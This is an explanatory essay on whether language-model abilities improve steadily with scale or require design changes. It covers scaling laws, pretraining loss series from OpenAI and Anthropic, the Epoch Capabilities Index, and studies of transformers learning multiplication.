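# Do AI capabilities improve steadily with scale, or do some need a change in design?

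## Language models, scale and the question

Much of the recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has come from training larger models on more data with more computation. Some researchers expect this method to eventually produce every ability that people have, while others think certain abilities need a different kind of system. In this debate, scale means the amount of computation, data and parameters (adjustable numbers) used in training a model. Design means everything else about the system, including its architecture, its training method and the procedure for using it.

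The dispute mostly concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki traces how the company's models got better at handling text. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of reasoning written out in steps. Nobody had to invent separate techniques for writing paragraphs and holding conversations.

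More scale may not enable language models to learn on the job. New employees improve over months and remember what they learn, but developers normally fix a language model's parameters before release, so a conversation on Monday does not change the model on Tuesday. Kesslen reports in *AI agents still act like ‘Day 1 employees,’ Glean CEO says* that the co-founder of Glean, which sells AI tools to businesses, complains that agents with access to all the right company data still behave like people on their first day. Glean sells a remedy for this problem, so the remark is mainly an illustration. But some researchers share the complaint and think that more scale will not solve the problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, has co-founded a laboratory to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton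 and Khurram Javed*.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The computation depends on the model's parameters, also called weights. Large models have billions of them. Almost all large language models arrange these parameters in an architecture called the transformer, which dates from 2017.

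The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The parameters start at random values. A training program runs the model on passages from a huge collection of text, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable. It does this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for estimating it. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For N parameters and D tokens, total compute C is therefore about 6ND. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives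 about 3 × 10²³ operations. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so each generation took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before.

A pretrained model continues text, which may not answer a question or finish a piece of work, so developers add post-training. An important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have used this method to train models to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model can build on before it answers. The model runs once for every token, so a longer chain of thought requires more inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. OpenAI's chart for o1, an early model of this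 type, showed that accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition for school students rose with both training compute and inference compute.

### Loss and the scaling law

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text. They take a test text that they have kept out of the training data. For each token they note the probability p that the model gave to it before seeing it, and they average the negative logarithms:

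L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. A lower loss is better. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

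OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below 2.3. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal computer code, according to The Vanguard USA's news report *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). These values therefore do not carry over to ordinary prose or to other companies' models.

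A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss changes with scale. In its basic form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also uses, it reads:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not fully predictable. The constant a sets the size of the loss above L₀, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks. Every doubling of compute multiplies it by 2^(−b), so on a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −b. A developer can fit the three constants to small training runs and use the formula to estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

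Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first widely known laws of this kind for language models, using transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their version had no floor, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by only about 11 percent. Changing the network's shape while holding its size fixed made little difference. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Both were transformers, however, so the result is little evidence about other designs.

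Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. With compute fixed at 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so there is a best way to divide compute between model size and training tokens. At that division, both penalties fall as the same power of compute, αβ/(α+β), and the formula reduces to the simpler one above, with E as L₀ and αβ/(α+β) as b.

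Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in about equal proportion, and attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's training schedule, which did not suit its shorter runs. They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. So a scaling law describes a particular way of training, and a better way can improve performance without extra compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers have since moved further towards small models trained on a great deal of data, because small models are cheaper to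 run.

These formulas summarize past training runs, and researchers are still working out why loss follows a power law. One popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines, is that the pattern comes from power laws already present in the data, such as the way word frequencies fall off from common words to rare ones. A formula that fits past runs well also may not predict larger runs well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

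### The scaling hypothesis and the opposing claim

A falling loss alone does not show what a model can do. The scaling hypothesis adds the claim that a simple, general design, given enough computation and varied enough data, will acquire the abilities that make up intelligence without anyone having to build them in one by one.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 soon after the release of GPT-3, the essayist Gwern argued that models can gain new abilities through scale without a major change in design. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and had nearly the same design, yet it could learn a new task from examples in its input, which no one had designed it to do. Gwern's explanation is that a small network can lower its loss on sums by memorising some of them. Once the data includes more sums than the network could store, memorising stops helping, and the simplest set of parameters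 that still predicts well is one that carries out addition. Gwern argues that more general skills, including learning from examples, arise for the same reason, because past a certain point a model has no simpler way to keep improving its predictions.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version is that error falls as a power of compute, which an experiment could refute. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. They argue that no experiment can refute the strong version because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Pachocki concedes part of this when he writes that it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular values of the loss. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI now expects further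 "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, a prediction that is more definite about when abilities will appear but still vague about which ones.

People on the other side accept that loss falls with scale, but they claim that some abilities do not come with lower loss, or not at any scale anyone could reach, and that getting them will take new ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on start-ups trying other designs, describes suspicions that the structure of a language model cannot represent the world as people do, and that the training method keeps it from learning as well as people do. Forethought argues that some more efficient way of learning must be possible, because the human mind becomes generally intelligent without reading an entire internet.

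Supporters of scaling can answer that people once thought in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from text in the input, would also need special machinery, but GPT-3 acquired it without any. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether the abilities still missing resemble in-context learning. The article in Transformer acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, but continued gains in some abilities are not evidence about whether scaling will improve those that have not improved so far.

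### The first-step fallacy

The argument is much older than language models. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) objected to two researchers who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he replied, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Dreyfus asked whether the field was on a continuum, where each advance is merely harder than the last, or facing a discontinuity. One of his examples was machine translation. Early programs looked up words one at a time and gave quick results, but after about ten years and 16 million dollars of public money, researchers still had no way to choose the right word from context. Treating any early improvement as a step along a continuous path to the goal, without showing that such a path exists, has since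 become known as the first-step fallacy, a term Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same fallacy among commentators who called the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-3 steps toward general intelligence.

Dreyfus's point is about logic, and it still holds even though some of his forecasts were wrong. He thought that digital computers could not understand natural language in context, and that doing so would require an entirely different sort of machine. Digital computers now translate between hundreds of languages and hold fluent conversations, but they use networks trained on data, a very different method from the hand-written rules and search procedures he was criticising. Both sides can draw on this history, because the old methods did not develop into the new ability, but the digital computer itself was not the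 barrier Dreyfus thought it was.

### Why forecasters care

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that the trend will continue and that the target lies on it. Recent history gives reasons to check the first assumption. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article in Transformer, each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the compute of its predecessor, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern. Such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it.

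OpenAI's models became more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but the company's published losses show little difference between the two, as the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to models that reason at length, and that pretraining improved again only from GPT-5.3. A change in how the models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison. If his reading is right, though, a forecast of ability from pretraining loss alone would have missed most of that progress.

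The second assumption is harder to check. Even if a fitted curve reliably predicts when a model will reach a loss of 0.7, it would take separate evidence to know whether that model could remember in its second month at a company what it had learned in its first. A graph of loss against compute does not show whether that ability improves as loss falls.

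## What separates a difference of degree from a difference in kind

A language model may forget last month's work because it is too small, or because nothing in its design lets it keep what it has learned. Either cause can produce the same failure on a test. The two cases differ in how much the model would have to be scaled up to fix the failure, and researchers can at least try to estimate that amount.

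### The resource requirement

Let R(design, capability, reliability) stand for the resource requirement, which is the least computation, data or time with which a given design reaches a given capability at a given reliability. To take invented numbers, a transformer might need 10²² operations of training to translate news articles acceptably nine times in ten, and 10²⁴ to do so 99 times in a hundred. If no amount would be enough, R is infinite. An ability that a system lacks then falls under one of three headings:

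- Within reach: R is an amount that developers can expect to afford. A system with the ability differs from one without it only in degree.
- Steep requirement: R is finite, but it grows exponentially, or as a very high power, with the difficulty of the task or the reliability asked for.
- Design limit: R is infinite. No amount of scale gives this design the ability, and a system that has it differs in kind.

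A steep requirement is a difference of degree in principle, since some finite amount of resources would meet it, but in practice it can act like a difference in kind. Suppose two designs both handle problems of size 20 today. For the first, the required resources R grow with the square of the problem size. For the second, R doubles whenever the size goes up by one. With a hundred times the resources, the first design reaches size 200, while the second does not reach 27. With a million times the resources, the first reaches 20,000 and the second just under 40.

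*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the extreme case of a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation so far. The table would work in principle, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, a table for conversations of only 20 tokens needs about 10⁹⁴ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the design is of no use to an engineer. The size of the table is not evidence against other designs, though. To show that they face the same problem, someone would have to prove that every program able to pass as human needs resources that grow this fast.

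### Multiplication under all three headings

Multiplying whole numbers is a convenient test because anyone can check the answer and make the problem harder by adding digits. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), when models must give the answer straight away without writing any working, most get more than 90 percent of three-digit products right, but even the leading models can't do five-digit products.

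Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, worked out how large a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to multiply n-digit numbers in one pass. The required size depends on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each internal value. At standard precision, roughly 32 bits, the network's width (the number of values it holds for each token) needs to grow no faster than n². The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly as the square of the width, so doubling the number of digits requires at most about 16 times as many parameters, which is steep but not exponential growth.

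Developers often run models at 4 or 8 bits to save money. Feng and colleagues proved that at a fixed low precision, the width a transformer needs to multiply n-digit numbers in one pass grows faster than any power of n. A large enough network could handle any particular n, if only by storing a table of all the products, but the table for 20-digit numbers has about 10⁴⁰ entries. The theorem also implies that every low-precision network fails at some length. Low-precision transformers can therefore multiply numbers of a given length in one pass if they are large enough, but multiplying numbers of every length would need a change in design.

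These results concern what a network could compute with the right parameters, which training may not find. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught multiplication to GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, using 808,000 examples for each length of number. They compared three training methods. One model trained only on problems and answers. A second learned to write out the steps of long multiplication before answering. A third started the same way, but the researchers then removed the steps a few tokens at a time as training continued, until the model answered directly.

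| Digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens in the written steps | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |

The number of tokens in the written steps grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. At that rate, multiplying two 100-digit numbers would take about 30,000 tokens, which current systems can generate. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so their results do not show that a model trained on nine-digit numbers could multiply ten-digit ones.

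If the model can call a calculator program, it only has to copy the two numbers in and the product out. The multiplication itself takes almost no compute, and the length of the numbers matters only because the model has to copy them.

### Four choices behind each verdict

The multiplication results show that a conclusion about a capability depends on which parts of the design stay fixed. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got fewer than 1 percent of the answers right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The two-layer network reached 99 percent when the researchers added a second training target, a running total that it had to predict at each digit. The first two results therefore don't show that transformers cannot learn the task.

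The researchers traced the failure of ordinary training to the middle digits of the product, which depend on many pairs of digits from the two numbers and on carries from earlier columns. The network quickly learned the digits at both ends, then got stuck at a point where no small adjustment of its parameters improved the middle ones. It predicted about 80 percent of individual digits correctly but almost no complete answers. The architecture was capable of the task, so the obstacle was the training method. The finding that size does not help may also be specific to this setup. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, another family of models built for arithmetic, whose accuracy on four-digit products rises from 80 percent at 100 million parameters to 95 percent at 2 billion.

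Whether a difference is one of degree or of kind also depends on how many tokens a model can use. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave leading models 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2 percent exactly right, using 21 tokens per problem. With the most reasoning, it got 97.8 percent right, using 8,749 tokens per problem. (The researchers told the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether they did.) Using several thousand tokens is practical for one multiplication but not for an engineering problem that contains ten thousand of them, so Kreitner and colleagues call both reasoning chains and calculators "crutches". They propose a change of design that turns each number into a single token made from its binary digits.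 With it, a model of 117 million parameters learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly.

Someone who demands higher reliability may reach a different verdict on the same model. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measures the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size a model can reach without making any mistakes. Without writing out steps, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6 percent on products up to 99 × 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. An average score can therefore hide a difference that matters to anyone who needs every answer to be right. The horizon is a fragile measure, because one mistake on a small problem lowers it and rewording the question can change it.

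The remaining choice is how to describe the capability. Almost any current model can add short numbers. No finite table of sums could cover numbers of every length, but Feng and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed size can, in principle, add numbers of any length if its precision is allowed to rise slowly with the length. People have limits too, because they run out of paper and time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* similarly argues that it is unclear what it would mean to pass as human in conversations of unlimited length, since no human could hold one. When the comparison is with people, a failure that begins only at a million digits is usually irrelevant.

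A claim that leaves any of these choices open, such as "Transformers can't multiply," is hard to test. A more testable claim is that a transformer trained only to predict the next token, using at most 10²⁷ operations, can't multiply five-digit numbers in one pass with 99 percent accuracy.

### More of the same, or a new design?

Design, as defined at the start, includes a model's architecture, its training and the procedure for using it. Adding a new component therefore changes the design, while enlarging an existing one uses more resources. This rule settles many cases, but people can still reasonably disagree about which additions are important enough to count as a change in design.

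Chain of thought can look like a difference of degree, because the parameters do not change and each further token is only another run of the same network. It can also look like a difference in kind, because the model reads back what it has written, so the number of operations it can perform in sequence grows with the length of the text. In a single pass, the number of layers sets that limit. The results of Deng and colleagues complicate the second reading. GPT-2 Small went from 0 to 100 percent accuracy on nine-digit multiplication when it wrote out the steps, but it also reached 99 percent without writing any after training that removed the steps. At that length, much of the benefit of the steps must have come from showing the model how to multiply. At 11 digits, the same network could not internalize all the steps and had to write some of them down.

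Introducing reinforcement learning is a change of design because it changes the training objective, while doing more of it later is a change of scale. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which only a tenth or a quarter of the multiplication examples in pretraining included written steps. When the model always picked its most probable token, its accuracy stayed close to zero throughout pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised it to 100 percent. The model had already seen the method of long multiplication in pretraining, so someone could object that reinforcement learning only brought out what was already there. But if more pretraining on the same mixture would have left accuracy near zero, then reinforcement learning did something for this ability that more pretraining could not.

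Lengthening a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is closer to a plain increase in resources, since reading ten documents instead of one needs no new principle. But very long inputs may take too much computation until a developer changes how the network compares tokens. That is a change in design, even if users notice only that the window is longer.

When a model uses tools, the disagreement is about whether a tool counts as part of the system. A company that wants correct invoices can treat the model and the calculator as one system, and that system can multiply. Sato leaves the calculator out because he wants to measure the model. He also notes that a model with a calculator can still make mistakes, for instance by working out a small product itself instead of calling the tool. Kreitner and colleagues object that if an outside program does all the arithmetic,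 the network cannot calculate with numbers in the middle of its own computation.

If a model has fixed parameters and starts each conversation with an empty input, no amount of training will let it know on Tuesday what a customer told it on Monday, as in the example from the first section. An external memory, such as a file in which a program keeps notes between conversations, makes this possible, even though the model reads the notes in the same way as any other text. For that ability, R is infinite without the file and small with it. Getting steadily better at a difficult skill, as a chess player does over a year of games, is a separate capability with its own requirement, and notes may not be enough for it.

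In all of these cases, comparing R before and after the addition is more useful than arguing over the word "new". If an addition cuts R tenfold, more time and money might have had the same effect. If it makes an infinite R finite, or makes R rise gently instead of steeply, they would not have.

### Sudden, unpredictable and human-like abilities

A sudden change can be a difference of degree, though people often take it for a change in kind. Water cools gradually and turns to ice at a threshold, and some philosophers call this a superficial difference in kind because an underlying difference of degree explains it. An emergent ability, at chance level in smaller models and well above chance in larger ones, is similar. If more scale alone produced it, R was finite, however abrupt the jump looked. A new design can also appear without a jump in performance. The first cars worked on a different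 principle from horses but were only slightly better at transporting people.

Whether people predicted an ability is a separate question from whether it needed a change in design. In-context learning surprised most people, yet GPT-3 acquired it through scale, while a proven design limit is entirely predictable.

An ability also doesn't have to work in a model as it does in people. Bai and colleagues examined a network that had learned four-digit multiplication with complete accuracy and found that it represented the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, which no school teaches. A model's method can also change while its design stays the same. Sato compared accuracy on multiplication with how often items occur in a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 for the largest. He takes this as a sign that small models mostly remember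 products and large ones mostly calculate them. If he is right, greater scale changed how the models solve the problem.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version of the scaling hypothesis from the first section uninteresting on its own. It concerns only falling error, not any capability, so by itself it has no bearing on R. Researchers care about falling error because they expect abilities to come with it.

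An idea that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis connects the two. It resembles Gwern's argument about memorising, but adds that, in place of memorised text, a model may learn something like a simulation of whatever produced the data. They find some support for this in a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello, which formed an internal picture of the board that affected its moves. They also point out that few studies have measured how the complexity of what a model has learned changes during training, which is what the hypothesis is about.

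The strong version also claims that new abilities emerge. Following earlier critics of emergence, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take "emerge" to mean that an ability appears both sharply and unpredictably. The unpredictability protects the claim from refutation, because if a larger model shows no new ability, a supporter can always say that the next one will. Psychologists also call some human abilities emergent, but they start with abilities that people are known to have. They then compare explanations of how simpler processes produce those abilities, and these explanations can be refuted.

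IQ tests measure something in people because a person who does well on one kind of problem tends to do well on others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also argue that language models' scores lack this pattern, and that an IQ of 150 for GPT-4 is therefore close to meaningless. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, since a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before thermometers. They recommend that researchers publish their predictions before running a test and use several kinds of score.

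Their criticism is fair to the strong hypothesis as people usually state it, but a supporter could drop the claim of unpredictability and make a claim about R instead. That claim must name a budget, such as 10²⁸ operations, for an experiment to be able to refute it, because otherwise there is always a larger amount of scale to try. One success would refute the sceptics' claim that a design can never do something, but only a mathematical argument could prove it, however many times the design fails.

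### Whether small changes add up

Most AI progress combines greater scale and new designs with a steady stream of minor improvements. In online debates about AI forecasts, people disagree about whether such improvements can add up to a change in kind. Those who think so point to evolution, which produced human intelligence through a long series of small modifications, none of which marked the start of general intelligence. It is equally hard to identify a single improvement that made modern language models work. On this view, developers might keep adjusting these models until the result deserves to be called a new architecture, without ever making one large change.

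The reply is that evolution and invention search in different ways. Evolution changes genomes a little at a time, and every intermediate creature has to be able to live. Training is similar, since each small change to a network's parameters leaves a working network. Inventors can't proceed by such small steps. They didn't reach the aeroplane by improving carriages or the nuclear bomb by adjusting the recipe for TNT, but had to combine ideas from elsewhere. On this argument, the design that reaches general intelligence will probably come from a line of research that is now out of favour.

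Defenders of gradual progress answer that improvement requires only many separate ideas that each help somewhat, even if the path is not smooth. In a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate changes, an average speedup of about 14 percent per change. The transformer was also less of a leap than it seems, because attention, its central mechanism, had already been used in machine translation for three years. The other side can accept all of this, because performance may rise smoothly even while one design replaces another, as when cars replaced horses. Smooth performance is therefore not evidence that small changes to today's design are enough.

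Framing the question in terms of R resolves part of this dispute. If R doubles with every extra digit, a 15-fold efficiency gain adds fewer than four digits, and if R is infinite it adds none. Many such gains together can help a great deal with abilities within reach, but they cannot remove a design limit. The change that does remove one need not be large or difficult. Bai and colleagues added a training target that took only a few lines of mathematics, and it achieved what six times as many layers had not.

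## Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, and most of those tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose only 100 of a text's million tokens are answers to multiplication problems. If a better model raises the probability of each answer from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on each one falls by about 2.2, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.00022. A model could therefore go from failing at multiplication to mostly succeeding without any visible bend in its loss curve.

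### The loss of successive models

OpenAI's series from November 2026 gives the loss of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

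The series is ordered by date, and newer models differ from older ones in design as well as scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as support for his view that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help separate the effect of scale from that of better methods. A figure from Anthropic suggests that better methods matter a great deal. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, under five times Forethought's estimate for GPT-4.

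The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. thezvi, who reports both points, thinks an artefact is unlikely. Microsoft has since measured one of its own models on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, and got 0.819, close to the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such direct comparisons between companies are rare, but this one does not show whether the older points in OpenAI's series are right.

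Anthropic published its own series of loss measurements two weeks after OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025 all had 0.279. In 2026, the loss fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model. Anthropic uses different text and units, so its values are not comparable with OpenAI's, but both curves fall slowly for years and then faster in 2026.

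### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers measure models' progress with benchmarks, which are sets of scored problems. Each benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models soon reach the top score and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a chart on which scores for speech recognition were already climbing in 2013, while scores for reading comprehension rose sharply only after 2016, and nobody could have predicted the second rise from the first.

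The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark b gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

P(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

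A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 percent. As capability rises further, the score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100 percent, and α sets how steep the curve is. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 then fixes the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale.

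In an invented example, an easy benchmark has difficulty 120 and a hard one has difficulty 140, both with a slope of 0.1. A model at 130 should score 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one, and a model at 150 should score 95 and 73 percent. If an old model took only the easy benchmark and a new model took only the hard one, and both scored 73 percent, the method would put the old model at 130 and the new one at 150. This comparison is possible because other models were tested on both benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder the second one is.

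Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. On it, OpenAI's models rose from 127 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 20 points a year. A long rise of this kind is good evidence that new models keep beating old ones on a broad mixture of tests, including tests that were far too hard for the old models. (The rise has been faster since 2024, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports.)

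Scores on single tasks can still change suddenly while the index climbs steadily. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1, its score rises from 10 to 90 percent over 44 index points, which takes more than two years at 20 points a year. With a slope of 0.5, the same rise takes 9 points, or about five months. An index built from many benchmarks this steep, but of different difficulty, could rise at an even pace while abilities appeared one after another, each within half a year.

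Two models with the same index can also have different strengths, because the method gives each model only one number. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, Mokski and Sarkar (2026) sorted the tasks of GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work, by the department that would do them. GPT-5.6 scored higher than GPT-5.5 overall, but the gains varied between kinds of work. The index doesn't measure abilities that none of the benchmarks test, so a model that forgot everything between conversations could gain 50 points without remembering any more than before.

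### The same loss, different abilities

The two kinds of record can be set side by side for OpenAI's models. The losses are OpenAI's, on its own code, and the index scores come from Anthropic's version, as 机器之心 gives them:

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their index scores differ by up to 22 points. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning and chain of thought, which loss measured at the end of pretraining doesn't reflect. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

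Anthropic's models show smaller mismatches. Its unreleased model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). According to 机器之心, METR also found that progress on the index had not sped up nearly as much in 2026 as progress on loss. Although both measures are averages, a given fall in loss has gone with very different gains on benchmarks, depending on what the developers did after pretraining.

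### Whether a point is always the same size

Calling a rise of 20 points a year steady assumes that 20 points represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and often they don't. The hardness scale geologists use has the same problem. It ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, so it shows their order but not the size of the differences between them. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but by direct measurement corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is nearly four times as hard as corundum.

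The index has a similar problem, which a little algebra makes plain. Define a new capability score K = e^C and a new difficulty T = e^D. The formula for the predicted score then becomes

P = K^α / (K^α + T^α)

This version predicts the same score as the other version for each model on each benchmark, so no benchmark result can favour one over the other. But if C goes up by the same amount every year, K is multiplied by the same factor every year. The same test results can therefore show steady progress when measured by C and exponential progress when measured by K, and they could show slowing progress on a third scale.

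The order of the models is the same on every such scale. A sharp bend also appears on every such scale, because if the growth rate of C suddenly doubles, the growth rate of K doubles at the same moment. But changing the scale can straighten a gentle curve or bend it the other way, so anyone who claims that capability is gradually accelerating has to justify the choice of scale.

Loss has a firmer unit, natural-log units per token, but equal falls in loss need not mean equal gains in ability. OpenAI points out that nobody knows the floor, or lowest possible loss, for its test text, and expects smaller falls to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the models at about 0.76. That fall removed about half of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3.

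The resource requirement R from the previous section avoids part of this difficulty. It is measured in operations or dollars, which have equal units, and measuring it for a task at a stated success rate doesn't require a scale of general capability. But each answer applies to only one task, so researchers then have to find out whether scores on single tasks follow any law.

### Predicting single tasks

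Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for scaling laws without training any models. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found that three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The number that explained the most variation resembled general ability, and the other two resembled reasoning and programming.

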